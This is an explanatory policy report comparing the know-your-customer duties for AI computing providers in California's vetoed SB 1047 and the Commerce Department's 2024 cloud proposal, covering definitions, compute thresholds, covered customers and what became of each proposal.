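# Know-your-customer rules for AI computing in California's SB 1047 and the Commerce Department's 2024 cloud proposal

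## The two proposals and what became of them

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a business to establish who its customers are before or while it serves them. Governments first imposed such rules on banks. Two American proposals in 2024 would have extended them to companies that rent out computing power, the main resource for training a large artificial intelligence model.

The first proposal, section 22604 of Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, would have applied to operators of very large computing clusters, wherever their customers came from. The second was a rule proposed on 29 January 2024 by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency within the US Department of Commerce. It would have applied to American cloud providers with foreign customers, and also required them to report foreign customers who trained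 certain large AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and Commerce has not finalized its rule. No provider ever had to comply with either proposal, so any account of how they would have worked has to come from their texts.

### Renting computing power

A cloud provider sells access over the internet to the machines in its data centers, usually by the hour. When the customer gets plain processing, storage or networking and can run software of its choice, the industry calls the product infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the notice containing the Commerce proposal, explains that IaaS appeals to customers because they can use servers without the direct cost of running and maintaining them.

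An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's outputs fit the data. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. SB 1047 dealt with runs above 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, report that the computing power used in training had grown 55-million-fold since 2010, faster than hardware had become cheaper. They cite an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4, then one of the largest models. A run on that scale needs thousands of specialized chips, preferably in one place with very fast links between them. Building and maintaining such a facility is impractical for most developers, so they rent computing power instead.

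That dependence drew policymakers' attention to the provider. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the restrictions a year later, but these controls applied to physical chips. A Chinese company could still rent the same chips through the cloud, and American providers had no duty to verify who it was. Egan and Heim thought rented chips were easier to control than exported ones. Once a chip has left the country, the government can neither take it back nor govern its use. A cloud provider can cut off access at any moment, and it already meters each customer's use for billing. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have barred users in China and Macau from using controlled chips remotely. Egan and Heim opposed such a blanket ban because they expected American providers to lose market share while Chinese firms built their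 own capacity or found access elsewhere.

### The banking model and the case for copying it

The Bank Secrecy Act, which Congress strengthened in 2001 through the USA PATRIOT Act, requires American banks to run a customer identification program and find out who ultimately owns or controls a corporate customer. Banks rate customers by risk, examine the riskier ones more closely, monitor accounts over time and report suspicious activity to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. Egan and Heim write that regulators did not enforce the reporting duty between 1972 and 1985, and that banks largely ignored it until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led them to comply. Customers learned to split cash transactions to keep each under the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice known as structuring, which Congress later made a crime. Compliance with financial-crime rules cost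 American institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022.

Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Heim, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, nevertheless argued that a version of the model would suit computing power, or "compute". Under their scheme, the government would set a threshold number of operations, about as many as were used to train the largest existing models, and revise it regularly as training methods improved. Providers bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations without looking at a customer's code or data. They would track each customer's running total, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and complete their checks before the customer crossed it.

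The checks resemble a bank's. The provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and senior managers, the identity of the beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control the company) and a general statement of what the computing was for. It would compare these with government registries and sanctions lists, keep records, and report any customer that fitted a "high-risk" profile drawn up by the government. It would also use this process to refuse sales that other laws prohibited. Egan and Heim wanted the Commerce Department to run the scheme through a new unit.

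They expected the burden to be light because they expected a few customers to use enormous quantities of compute and everyone else to stay far below the threshold. They based this forecast on the cost of frontier training and offered no customer data to support it. The forecast was plausible in 2023 because an order worth tens of millions of dollars usually goes through a sales team, so the provider already knows something about the buyer.

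Checking what a customer intends to do is harder than checking who it is. A company already has its incorporation papers and ownership details on hand because its bank will have asked for them. But a provider often cannot tell from outside whether a customer is training a model or merely running one, and some providers sell "confidential" computing designed to prevent them from seeing what customers do. Egan and Heim suggested relying on rough signs, such as the number of chips, the hours of use and how the chips are networked, and asking for more information when these did not match the customer's account. Structuring is also a risk, because a developer could divide a project among several providers. Providers could share information to detect this, but antitrust law may prevent them from doing so. Egan and Heim also conceded that some dangerous models, including specialized ones relevant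 to biological or chemical weapons, need too little compute for a compute threshold to catch.

For legal authority, the paper cited an existing executive order, Order 13984, which told Commerce to write customer-identification rules for all IaaS. The paper proposed two tiers, a light check across the whole market and a thorough one for customers at the frontier. The Commerce proposal, three months later, was somewhat similar, with identity checks for IaaS accounts in general and a separate report on large training runs, but it covered only foreign customers. SB 1047 had the compute threshold and applied regardless of nationality, but it had no lighter check for customers below the threshold. These similarities do not prove that the drafters of either proposal used the paper.

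### The federal proposal

The federal rule began as a measure against foreign hackers, who rented American servers, used them for theft or espionage, and moved to new ones before investigators could catch up. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. The order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which covers national emergencies of foreign origin. Section 1 directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations requiring American IaaS providers to verify the identity of foreign persons who opened or held accounts. It allowed exemptions for providers that followed good security practice. Section 2 provided for "special measures" that let the Secretary prohibit or restrict accounts linked to foreign countries or persons with a record of abuse.

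Commerce began by publishing an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which agencies use to seek views before drafting a rule, on 24 September 2021. It received 21 comments. According to a later summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security, commenters generally supported checking the identity of all prospective customers, though most worried that compliance would be expensive. Some wanted the definition of a provider to be as broad as possible, while others wanted it to exclude companies that sell finished software over the internet. A few thought identity checks would be futile because capable attackers know how to get past them. The comments also indicated that providers collected no uniform set of data before opening an account, although they normally asked for an email address and a means of payment.

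More than two years separated that notice from a draft rule. In the meantime the Biden administration's 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy had promised to carry out Trump's order, and on 30 October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110, a long order on AI, enlarged the job. Two parts of it matter here:

- Section 4.2(c) told Commerce to propose that IaaS providers report any foreign person who dealt with them to train a large AI model with capabilities usable in malicious cyber activity. Providers would also have to bar foreign resellers, meaning foreign companies that buy American computing services in order to sell them on, unless the resellers sent in the same kind of report about their own customers.
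- Section 4.2(d) told Commerce to propose that providers make sure those resellers verified their foreign customers' identities.

The proposal of 29 January 2024 carried out both orders in one 38-page *Federal Register* document. Its customer identification program (CIP), the written program by which a provider would collect customer information and verify foreign customers, came from Order 13984. Its training report, in proposed section 7.308, came from Order 14110. Banking offered a precedent, and the Bureau of Industry and Security noted in its press release of the same day, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), that similar KYC requirements "already exist in other industries".

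Comments were due by 29 April 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, asked the government to revise or rescind Order 13984 itself, the order underlying the proposal. It argued that KYC requirements are costly, hard on small businesses and ineffective against abuse of IaaS at scale. Commerce continued with the proposal. The department's fall 2024 regulatory agenda, a twice-yearly list of rules in progress, placed it at the "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). The label meant that a final rule was the next planned step, though not necessarily ready.

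### The California bill

SB 1047 reached the California Senate on 7 February 2024, nine days after the Commerce proposal appeared, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill. Most of the final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), concerns the companies that develop the largest models. They would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, build in the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

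Section 22604 of SB 1047, little more than a page long, would have required "a person that operates a computing cluster" to have written policies for dealing with any customer who used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public cloud cluster meant to support research and widen access to computing. CalCompute would have made California a supplier of computing power, but it had no role in checking other suppliers' customers.

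The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024 and the Senate on 29 August. Newsom vetoed it the following month, so section 22604 never became law. He then convened a working group on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, to put the group's recommendations into law.

### What is left

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, revived CalCompute and left out the duty on cluster operators. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill as amended that month, calls it "much narrower than its predecessor" and lists its provisions. Developers of the most powerful models must report critical safety incidents and publish accounts of how they manage catastrophic risks, and employees who report dangers get legal protection. A consortium must deliver a plan for CalCompute by 1 January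 2027. None of the listed provisions requires a company that rents out computing power to identify a customer or ask what the computing is for.

The two halves of the Commerce proposal have fared differently. On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump revoked Order 14110, which removed the presidential instructions behind the training report and the specific duties concerning foreign resellers. Order 13984, which Trump himself issued, appears to stand. It depends on a national emergency first declared in 2015. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), dated 24 March 2026, extends that emergency for another year. The notice lists both orders among the steps taken under the emergency but marks only Order 14110 as revoked.

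The status of the proposed rule itself is less clear. It is missing from the spring 2025 agenda as reproduced in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). Two entries there look similar, one on cloud computing products and services and one on reporting the development of advanced AI models and computing clusters, but both are separate rulemakings. The fall 2024 agenda had listed counterparts of both alongside the customer-identification rule. The rule's absence from the 2025 list does not mean it was withdrawn, because the list omits rules that an agency has postponed to the long term.

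A 2026 agenda summary by a trade-law firm, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* (2026), includes long-term, completed and withdrawn items, but Commerce's proposed cloud rule is not among them. The firm selected rules that affect international trade, however, so it may have left out a cloud-security rule. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an entry in an independent database of federal rules, shows no final rule matched to the proposal. Commerce has probably left the rule pending, neither finishing it nor formally withdrawing it.

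If the Commerce Department revived its 2024 proposal, it could cite a standing presidential order as authority for customer identification and the special measures, but it would need new authority for the training report.

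## Which providers and which customers were covered

Section 22604 of SB 1047 covered a company only if it ran one of the largest computing installations in the world. The Commerce proposal defined providers by their nationality and the type of service they sold, so it treated a two-person hosting firm the same way as Amazon.

### California's computing cluster

The enrolled version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a computing cluster as machines that are "transitively connected" by data center networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. The connection between two machines can be direct or pass through other machines. Together, the machines must have a theoretical maximum capacity of at least 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second (calculations on whole numbers or on numbers that can have fractional parts), and they must be usable for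 training AI.

The operator also had to be a "person", which covered individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organizations, but not public bodies. If a state agency had run CalCompute, the public cluster planned in the same bill, it would have had no duty under section 22604 to identify its customers.

The definition closely resembles one in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which used the same speed and capacity figures in a temporary test to determine which AI models cloud providers should report. But the order counted only machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", and SB 1047 has no such condition. Under the California bill, two buildings miles apart could have formed one cluster if a fast enough link joined them, although their operator might have argued that a long-distance cable is not "data center networking".

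The bill does not define "operates", so it can be unclear which company is the operator when several share a site, as they often do. For example, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI data centers, lists the cloud company CoreWeave as the owner of a site called Helios and Microsoft as the user. Microsoft also sells cloud computing, and if it rented the Helios capacity to its own customers, each company could have argued that the other was the operator. The Commerce proposal does give an example of a related case, in which one company trains a model on equipment housed in another company's building, and the company doing the training is responsible for reporting it.

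### How many chips make a cluster

Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI training in 2024, gives a sense of how large 10^20 operations per second is. Nvidia rates the version for large servers at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Numbers with fewer bits, called lower-precision numbers, are less exact, but the chip can process them faster.

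Both ratings are marked with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's *H100*, a specification page for the chips in the university's cluster, explains that the starred figures assume "sparsity" and that the figures without it are half as large. Sparsity is a shortcut for models in which many of the numbers are zero. The chip skips multiplications by zero, but the rating counts them as if they had been done. Without the shortcut, the calculation is "dense", and the 16-bit rating falls to about 990 trillion operations per second. At that rate, reaching 10^20 operations per second takes roughly 101,000 chips.

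The table below repeats the division for the 8-bit ratings and counts the data centers in Epoch AI's records that were large enough at two dates. Epoch AI converts each site's chips into "H100 equivalents" to compare sites with different hardware.

| Rating used for the H100 | Chips needed for 10^20 operations per second | Sites of that size, end of 2024 | Sites of that size, end of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
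| 16-bit, dense | about 100,000 | 1 | 22 |
| 8-bit, dense | about 50,000 | 5 | 32 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | about 25,000 | 7 | 37 |

SB 1047 did not specify a numerical precision, so its threshold could be read as 25,000 H100 chips or as 100,000. The words "theoretical maximum" favor the highest rating, and therefore the lowest chip count. The reference to integer operations does too, because the H100's 8-bit integer rating matches that highest rating, at 3,958 trillion operations per second. But the sparsity rating counts operations the chip never performs, and most large training runs in 2024 used 16-bit numbers. An operator with 60,000 H100s could have reasonably argued that section 22604 did not apply to it, though the California attorney general could have reasonably disagreed.

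Commerce cleared up part of this problem in a separate proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024, two weeks after the Legislature passed SB 1047. It would have required American companies to report their large models and clusters. The proposal set the cluster threshold just above 10^20 operations per second "without sparsity", which rules out the count of 25,000 chips but leaves both dense counts possible. It also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, as is usual in the industry. SB 1047 doesn't specify this, and an operator who counted the step as one operation would have needed twice as many chips to reach its threshold.

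The uncertainty about how to count operations would have mattered most at the start. When the California Senate gave the bill its final vote on 29 August 2024, the largest site in Epoch AI's data was Google's in Papillion, Nebraska, with the equivalent of 80,000 H100s. The section therefore covered no known site that day by the dense 16-bit count. Four days later, Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, reached the equivalent of about 100,000. If 8-bit operations with sparsity were counted instead, seven sites would have qualified by the end of the year.

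Since then the record for the largest site has doubled about every seven months. Meta's Prometheus site had the equivalent of 760,000 H100s in late May 2026, several times the threshold on any of the three counts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computing hardware. SB 1047 required a state agency to update the thresholds for covered models every year, but not the cluster threshold. Section 22604 would have applied to more operators each year as hardware improved, and the choice of precision would have affected a smaller share of them.

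These counts are rough. Epoch AI can count buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one data center, and they "may or may not be networked together", so a site is not necessarily one cluster. The bottom row is probably also missing some clusters, because Epoch AI mostly tracks sites planned for 100 megawatts or more, while 25,000 H100s, at no more than 700 watts each, need only 17.5 megawatts for the chips themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated for the September 2024 proposal that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. Its definition of a cluster was a little stricter than California's, with a minimum network speed of 300 gigabits per second instead of 100, but the number for SB 1047 would probably have been of the same order.

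Section 22604 sets no territorial limit. Of the seven sites from 2024, six were in US states other than California and one was in Malaysia. If a court had confined the section to machines in California, the section would have covered none of them. A court might instead have looked at where the operator did business, which would have brought in Google's sites in Nebraska, Iowa and Ohio.

### The federal definition of a provider

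The US Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) defines a provider as any "United States person" that offers an IaaS product. US persons are citizens, lawful permanent residents, entities organized under US law and anyone located in the United States. The definition sets no minimum for a provider's size, revenue or number of chips.

The proposal defines IaaS in the usual way, as a service on which customers can run software of their own choice. The definition includes free trials and covers both virtual servers, where several customers share one physical machine, and "bare-metal" servers, where one customer has the whole machine. It applies whether the provider helps to configure and maintain the system or simply keeps it available.

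The Bureau of Industry and Security read this definition broadly in its preamble, the explanatory part of the notice. It included three services that most people would not call rented computing:

- content delivery networks, which keep copies of a website's files close to its visitors
- proxy services, which pass on internet traffic for their customers
- domain name resolution, which turns a web address into the numerical address of a machine

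The bureau left out domain name registration, reasoning that a registrar provides no processing, storage or network. More generally, it said the definition covers every service in which customers contract for access to hardware they do not control. This is broader than the regulation's wording. A customer of a domain name resolution service does not usually install software on the provider's machines, and if lack of control over hardware were enough, ordinary webmail would also qualify. A proxy company could reasonably have challenged the bureau's reading.

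American resellers also counted as providers. A firm that rented servers from a large cloud company and resold the capacity under its own name would have needed its own customer identification program, although it could have adopted its supplier's program by agreement.

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The low figure covers a core group of infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers and would hold only if they had no American resellers. The high figure adds all 1,812 firms that the Census Bureau classed as telecommunications resellers in 2020, though the Bureau of Industry and Security thought most of them sold no IaaS. The range is therefore a poor guide to how many companies would have had to comply. Twenty-five also seems low because the definition mentions virtual private servers, which many small hosting firms sell.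 In its September 2024 proposal, the bureau treated the census category for computing infrastructure and web hosting as the most suitable, but it had not used that category for the January count.

### Objections to the federal definition

Commerce had limited freedom to narrow the definition, because Executive Order 13984 already defined a provider as any US person offering any IaaS product. Some commenters on the 2021 advance notice asked Commerce to cover only the products that foreign attackers used most. That would have reduced the burden on providers of other products, but attackers could have switched to those products.

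The bureau asked whether small resellers would find it harder to write an identification program. In its upper estimate, 99 percent of the telecommunications resellers had 500 or fewer employees. Letting small resellers use a supplier's program would have saved them some drafting, but they would still have had to check their own customers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also complained in 2024 about the burden on small businesses.

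Many commenters also hoped to avoid the cost by following best practices, so the proposal allowed the Secretary of Commerce to exempt a provider from the identification program if it had good measures against abuse of its services. An exempt provider would still have had to file training reports. Some commenters opposed any exemptions because they thought these would defeat the purpose of the order. The exemption might have been worth little to a small firm, since the firm would have had to set up an abuse-prevention program, get a board or senior manager to approve it and then apply to the Secretary.

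The bureau left foreign subsidiaries out of the proposal after commenters argued that including them would exceed the order, which was about threats from American IaaS products. The proposal did cover foreign branches, which are part of the same legal entity as the American company. An American cloud company's obligations abroad would therefore have depended on its corporate structure. If its Irish subsidiary owned servers in Dublin and signed its own customers, the proposal would not have applied to those customers. If the subsidiary instead sold capacity on its parent's servers, it might have counted as a foreign reseller, depending on whether its arrangement with the parent was an "account".

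### Which customers counted

SB 1047 did not define "customer" or distinguish customers by nationality. Coverage depended on whether the customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. A government agency could have been a customer, since only the operator had to be a nongovernmental body. Unlike the federal definition of IaaS, the bill did not require that customers be able to run software of their own choice.

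Under the Commerce proposal, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US person. US persons include everyone located in the United States, so the category does not depend on citizenship alone. A French student in Boston and an American citizen living in Paris are both US persons, while a French citizen in Paris is a foreign person.

If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to consider its beneficial owners, meaning individuals who exercise "substantial control" over the company or who own or control at least 25 percent of it. The proposal exempted an account only if the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. A single foreign beneficial owner was therefore enough to bring an American company's account under the rules, even if that owner joined after the account was opened. To determine which accounts were exempt, a provider would have had to ask all its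 customers some questions, including Americans.

### Six test cases

The table applies both texts to six customers. The two laboratories are assumed to rent enough computing power to train a covered model.

| Customer | SB 1047 | Commerce proposal |
|---|---|---|
| US laboratory with only US beneficial owners | Covered | Not covered, once the provider has established its status |
| French laboratory renting in Virginia | Covered, if the bill applied to clusters in Virginia | Covered |
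| French shop with a small web server | Not covered | Covered |
| US company 30 percent owned by a foreign individual living abroad | Covered only if it uses enough computing power | Covered |
| Foreign reseller | Covered only if it uses enough computing power | Covered, along with its foreign customers |
| Developer using its own cluster | No customer to check | No IaaS on offer, so no provider |

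The federal proposal was unclear about US laboratories that trained models for foreign clients. The duty to file a training report extended to transactions "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person", and two of the proposal's examples involve an American company training a model for a foreign one. But another provision exempted accounts with only American owners from all the rules. A cloud provider with such a customer would have had reason to ask Commerce which provision prevailed.

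The French laboratory is a foreign customer even though the machines are in Virginia, because the test is the customer's location. If it set up a Delaware subsidiary to sign the contract, the customer would be a US person, and the provider would have to look for a foreign beneficial owner. Beneficial owners are individuals, and a laboratory with many shareholders might have none with 25 percent. Whether the subsidiary had a foreign beneficial owner would then depend on whether someone in France had substantial control over it. The proposal did not define "substantial control", and the bureau asked the public what it should mean.

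In practice, the two proposals differ most in how they treat small foreign customers, such as a French shop renting a server from an American provider. SB 1047 would have let California's operators ignore the shop, while the Commerce proposal would have required the provider to verify the shop's identity before opening an account, even for a free trial. Small foreign customers must greatly outnumber foreign AI laboratories, so most federal identity checks would have concerned businesses like this one. Commerce included them because it was also concerned about hacking, and an attacker may need only one cheap server, which can look much like the shop's from outside.

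A US company with a 30 percent owner who was a foreign individual would clearly have fallen under Commerce's proposed identification program, because the threshold was 25 percent. The company would not have been covered if that owner were an American citizen living abroad. It also might not have been covered if the owner were a foreign corporation, unless an individual behind that corporation owned or controlled at least 25 percent of the company. It is less clear whether the training report would have applied. The company is a US person, so a contract it makes for its own purposes is not obviously a transaction by or for a foreign person. But the report had to name the customer's "foreign beneficial owner", which suggests that the drafters expected reports on companies like this.

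Under the Commerce proposal, a foreign reseller counts as a customer because it holds an account with the American provider. The provider would have had to make sure that the reseller checked the identity of its own foreign customers. SB 1047 has no provision on resellers. If a reseller's total use was large enough, the cluster operator would have had to identify the reseller but not necessarily its customers. A reseller with thousands of small clients could have reached that level of use without anyone training a large model, while a laboratory that rented through a reseller might have remained unknown to the operator.

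**The developer with its own cluster** might be the best equipped of the six to train a covered model. Epoch AI lists Meta as both owner and user of Prometheus. Section 22604 would have applied to Meta as an operator, but would have imposed duties only when a customer used the cluster. Other parts of SB 1047 would have regulated developers directly. An owner that rented out its machines would have a customer. This appears to have happened with Colossus 1, which Epoch AI now lists as owned by SpaceXAI and used by Anthropic. Commerce's January proposal also did not apply to a company that offered no computing to others. Its September 2024 proposal would have covered such a company, because it would have required American companies to report the large clusters they acquired, whether or not they had customers.

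## How much computing triggered each duty

Section 22604 of SB 1047 would have applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The Commerce proposal set no minimum amount of computing for its identity checks. Its requirement to report training depended on the size of the model, but Commerce planned to set the threshold later.

### "Sufficient to train a covered model"

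Until 2027, a covered model was normally one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. In the California Legislature's text, an operator's duties arose once a customer used computing "resources that would be sufficient" for training such a model. The bill set no time limit for that training, and any AI chip can perform 10^26 operations if it runs for long enough.

The time needed to reach 10^26 operations depends on the hardware's theoretical capacity and on utilization, the share of that capacity that a training run turns into useful calculation. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so utilization is always below 100 percent. At an assumed 40 percent utilization, a cluster at California's minimum of 10^20 operations per second would perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second and reach 10^26 in 2.5 million seconds,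 or about 29 days.

The table repeats the calculation for customers renting Nvidia H100s, using the chip's dense 16-bit rating of about 990 trillion operations per second. The right-hand column uses the bill's lower threshold for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data).

| What the customer rents | Time to 10^26 operations | Time to 3×10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| A whole cluster of 10^20 operations per second | 29 days | 9 days |
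| 25,000 H100s | 117 days | 35 days |
| 10,000 H100s | 292 days | 88 days |
| 1,000 H100s | 8 years | 2.4 years |

Whether a customer with 1,000 H100s would have counted depends on what "resources" meant. If it meant hardware, the customer would have counted from the first day, because 1,000 chips are enough given eight years. But one chip is also enough given 8,000 years, so this reading needs a cutoff, and the bill has none. If "resources" meant a total number of operations, the customer would have counted only after eight years of use. Operators could have applied that reading more easily because they already meter use, but it would have covered any large customer that stayed long enough.

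SB 1047 left operators to write their own policies, so each could have chosen the period over which to count a customer's computing. One might, for example, have checked every customer whose order could reach 10^26 operations within a year, which at the rates above means an order of about 8,000 H100s. The bill told operators to consider industry best practices and federal guidance, so they might have settled on a common period. Until they did, two operators with identical customers could have checked different ones.

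The rule for repeat customers suggests that the drafters had single large orders in mind. If a customer "repeatedly" used sufficient resources, the operator had to validate the customer's information and assess its plans again "prior to each utilization". That makes most sense if a utilization is a single order, because a running total over several years has no obvious second utilization. But if orders are counted singly, a customer could avoid the duties by placing several small ones.

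SB 1047's duties arose when a customer "utilizes" enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, but the operator then had to collect information from the "prospective customer" and assess what it intended to do. Read literally, the bill let an operator wait until the customer had used that much computing before asking about its plans. In practice, an operator would probably have checked large orders before accepting them.

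The words "would be sufficient" also mean that the customer did not have to train anything to trigger the duties. A company that rented 25,000 H100s to run a chatbot would have reached the threshold in about four months at the same utilization. The operator would have had to identify the company and assess whether it intended to train a covered model. The recordkeeping and shutdown duties would have applied even if the operator concluded that it did not.

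Operators could also have disagreed about how to count idle chip time. An invoice for rented computing shows hours, and converting hours into operations requires assuming a utilization rate. An operator that assumed 100 percent would have calculated that the customer renting the whole cluster crossed the threshold in less than 12 days, compared with 29 days at 40 percent. The word "sufficient" favors a realistic rate, since capacity that a training run cannot use does not help train a model.

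### The lower threshold for fine-tuning

SB 1047 also covered models made by fine-tuning an existing covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. This arguably lowered the trigger for cluster operators to 3×10^25 operations, because a customer using that much computing had enough to produce a covered model by fine-tuning. A cluster rated at 10^20 operations per second reaches that amount in about nine days.

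Section 22604 arguably covers fine-tuning even though it mentions only training, because the bill's definition of a developer describes fine-tuning as one way to perform "the initial training of a covered model".

A better objection to the lower figure, 3×10^25 operations, is that a customer cannot fine-tune a covered model without having one. A customer starting from nothing could not have trained a covered model with that much computing. The threshold would then have depended on whether the customer had or could get a copy of a covered model, which an operator would not normally know. A cautious operator would have applied the lower figure to everyone. The alternative was to ask each customer above 3×10^25 operations what model it was starting from, which is already much of the know-your-customer check.

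### The cost test

Under SB 1047, a training run of more than 10^26 operations produced a covered model only if it also cost more than $100 million at "the average market prices of cloud compute" when training began. A run of exactly 10^26 operations costs $100 million at a price of $1 per 10^18 operations. An H100 at 40 percent utilization performs about 1.43 × 10^18 operations an hour in 16-bit arithmetic, so that price equals about $1.43 per chip-hour. At lower hourly prices, the run, which takes about 70 million chip-hours, costs less than $100 million.

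Training in 8-bit arithmetic halves the chip-hours if utilization stays the same, and so doubles the break-even price to about $2.85.

| Price per H100-hour | 10^26 operations, 16-bit | 10^26 operations, 8-bit | Fine-tuning with 3×10^25 operations, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $70 million | $35 million | $21 million |
| $2 | $140 million | $70 million | $42 million |
| $3 | $210 million | $105 million | $63 million |
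| $4 | $281 million | $140 million | $84 million |

At $2 per chip-hour, the same number of operations would have produced a covered model in 16-bit arithmetic but not in 8-bit. The test for fine-tuning was much easier to meet, because a 16-bit run of 3×10^25 operations costs more than $10 million at any price above about 48 cents per chip-hour.

As computing prices fell, a new model would have needed more computing to meet the definition. At 70 cents per chip-hour, $100 million buys about 2×10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, twice the number in the definition. A faster chip at the same hourly price has a similar effect. The state agency could have changed the number of operations in its yearly updates, but the dollar amounts could have changed only with inflation.

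The bill did not say how to calculate the average price. A long contract for thousands of chips usually costs less per hour than a few chips rented for an afternoon, so the average depends on how much weight each gets. The bill let the developer make the assessment, as long as it was reasonable. In section 22604 the developer is the operator's customer, so the operator's duties depended partly on a calculation by the company it was supposed to check. An operator could have avoided this problem by ignoring cost and checking every customer that used enough computing to reach the operations threshold, though some of those checks would have been unnecessary.

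### The federal triggers

The Commerce proposal would have required cloud providers to check identities before opening accounts, so these checks did not depend on calculating how much computing a customer used. A foreign customer wanting one small server for an hour would have needed the same kind of check as one wanting 10,000 chips, although the provider could have adjusted its methods to the risk.

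The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that a provider file a training report whenever it had "knowledge" of a foreign person's transaction that "results or could result in" the training of a large AI model usable in malicious cyber activity. Knowledge included awareness that such a transaction was highly probable, and the government could infer that awareness if a provider deliberately ignored or avoided the facts.

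Three of the bureau's examples show how early or late the duty could arise:

- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a qualifying model on an American provider's machines. The agreement is reportable.
- An American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in computing credits, with reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train a qualifying model. This is reportable too.
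- An American company agrees to train a smaller model for a foreign client, and after training starts it learns that the model will meet the conditions after all. The transaction becomes reportable at that point.

In the first two cases, the customer may not have used any computing yet. SB 1047's duty, at least as worded, depended on use, so the federal duty would often have arisen earlier. The federal duty would also have been narrower in one respect, since a foreign weather service that rented a huge cluster for forecasting could have reached California's threshold without entering into a reportable transaction.

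The proposal defined a large AI model by its size and abilities. The model had to meet the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model", Order 14110's term for a powerful general-purpose model that could threaten security, or have other "technical parameters of concern". It also had to have capabilities that could aid or automate malicious cyber activity. The bureau's examples included finding software vulnerabilities, tricking people into giving up information, and spreading disinformation.

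Because a cloud provider cannot test a model that does not exist yet, Section 7.308 referred to technical conditions that Commerce would publish later in interpretive rules. The bureau suggested that these might include a threshold for the computing used in pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training. Commerce does not appear to have published any such conditions, and the revocation of Order 14110 ended the instruction to set them.

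The order did contain an interim test, in section 4.2(c)(iii), for use until Commerce set its own conditions. Its figures are close to California's:

| | SB 1047, before 2027 | Interim test in Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations for a new model | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Minimum cost | More than $100 million | None |
| Separate fine-tuning threshold | 3×10^25 operations and more than $10 million | None |
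| Cluster capacity | At least 10^20 operations per second | 10^20 operations per second |
| Cluster location | No condition | A single data center |
| Whose training | Any customer's | A foreign person's |

If a foreign laboratory had trained a model with 2×10^26 operations in one very large American data center, the run would normally have met both tests. If the same run had cost $90 million, it would have met only the federal test. If the laboratory had used two linked data centers, each too small to reach 10^20 operations per second alone, the run would not have met the federal test but might have met California's.

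Section 7.308 did not repeat the interim figures. If Commerce had finalized it after the revocation, providers would have had to report large models without a numerical threshold for "large".

### Whether a provider can recognize training

The proposal would have required providers to describe to Commerce the "mechanisms, services, software, systems, or tools" they used to detect a reportable training run, but it did not specify which tools would be adequate. The bureau asked the public what "red flags" should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a large model. Providers exempt from the identification program would not have had to provide this description.

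Besides the rough signs that Egan and Heim suggested, a provider may see how much power the chips draw and how much data passes between them. A typical large pre-training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a fairly steady rate for weeks, with constant traffic between them. A chatbot's workload is more likely to rise and fall with the number of people using it. A provider could misread these signs, because a large scientific simulation may also run steadily on many connected chips. A developer that wanted to hide a training run could also vary its pace, though the training would take longer.

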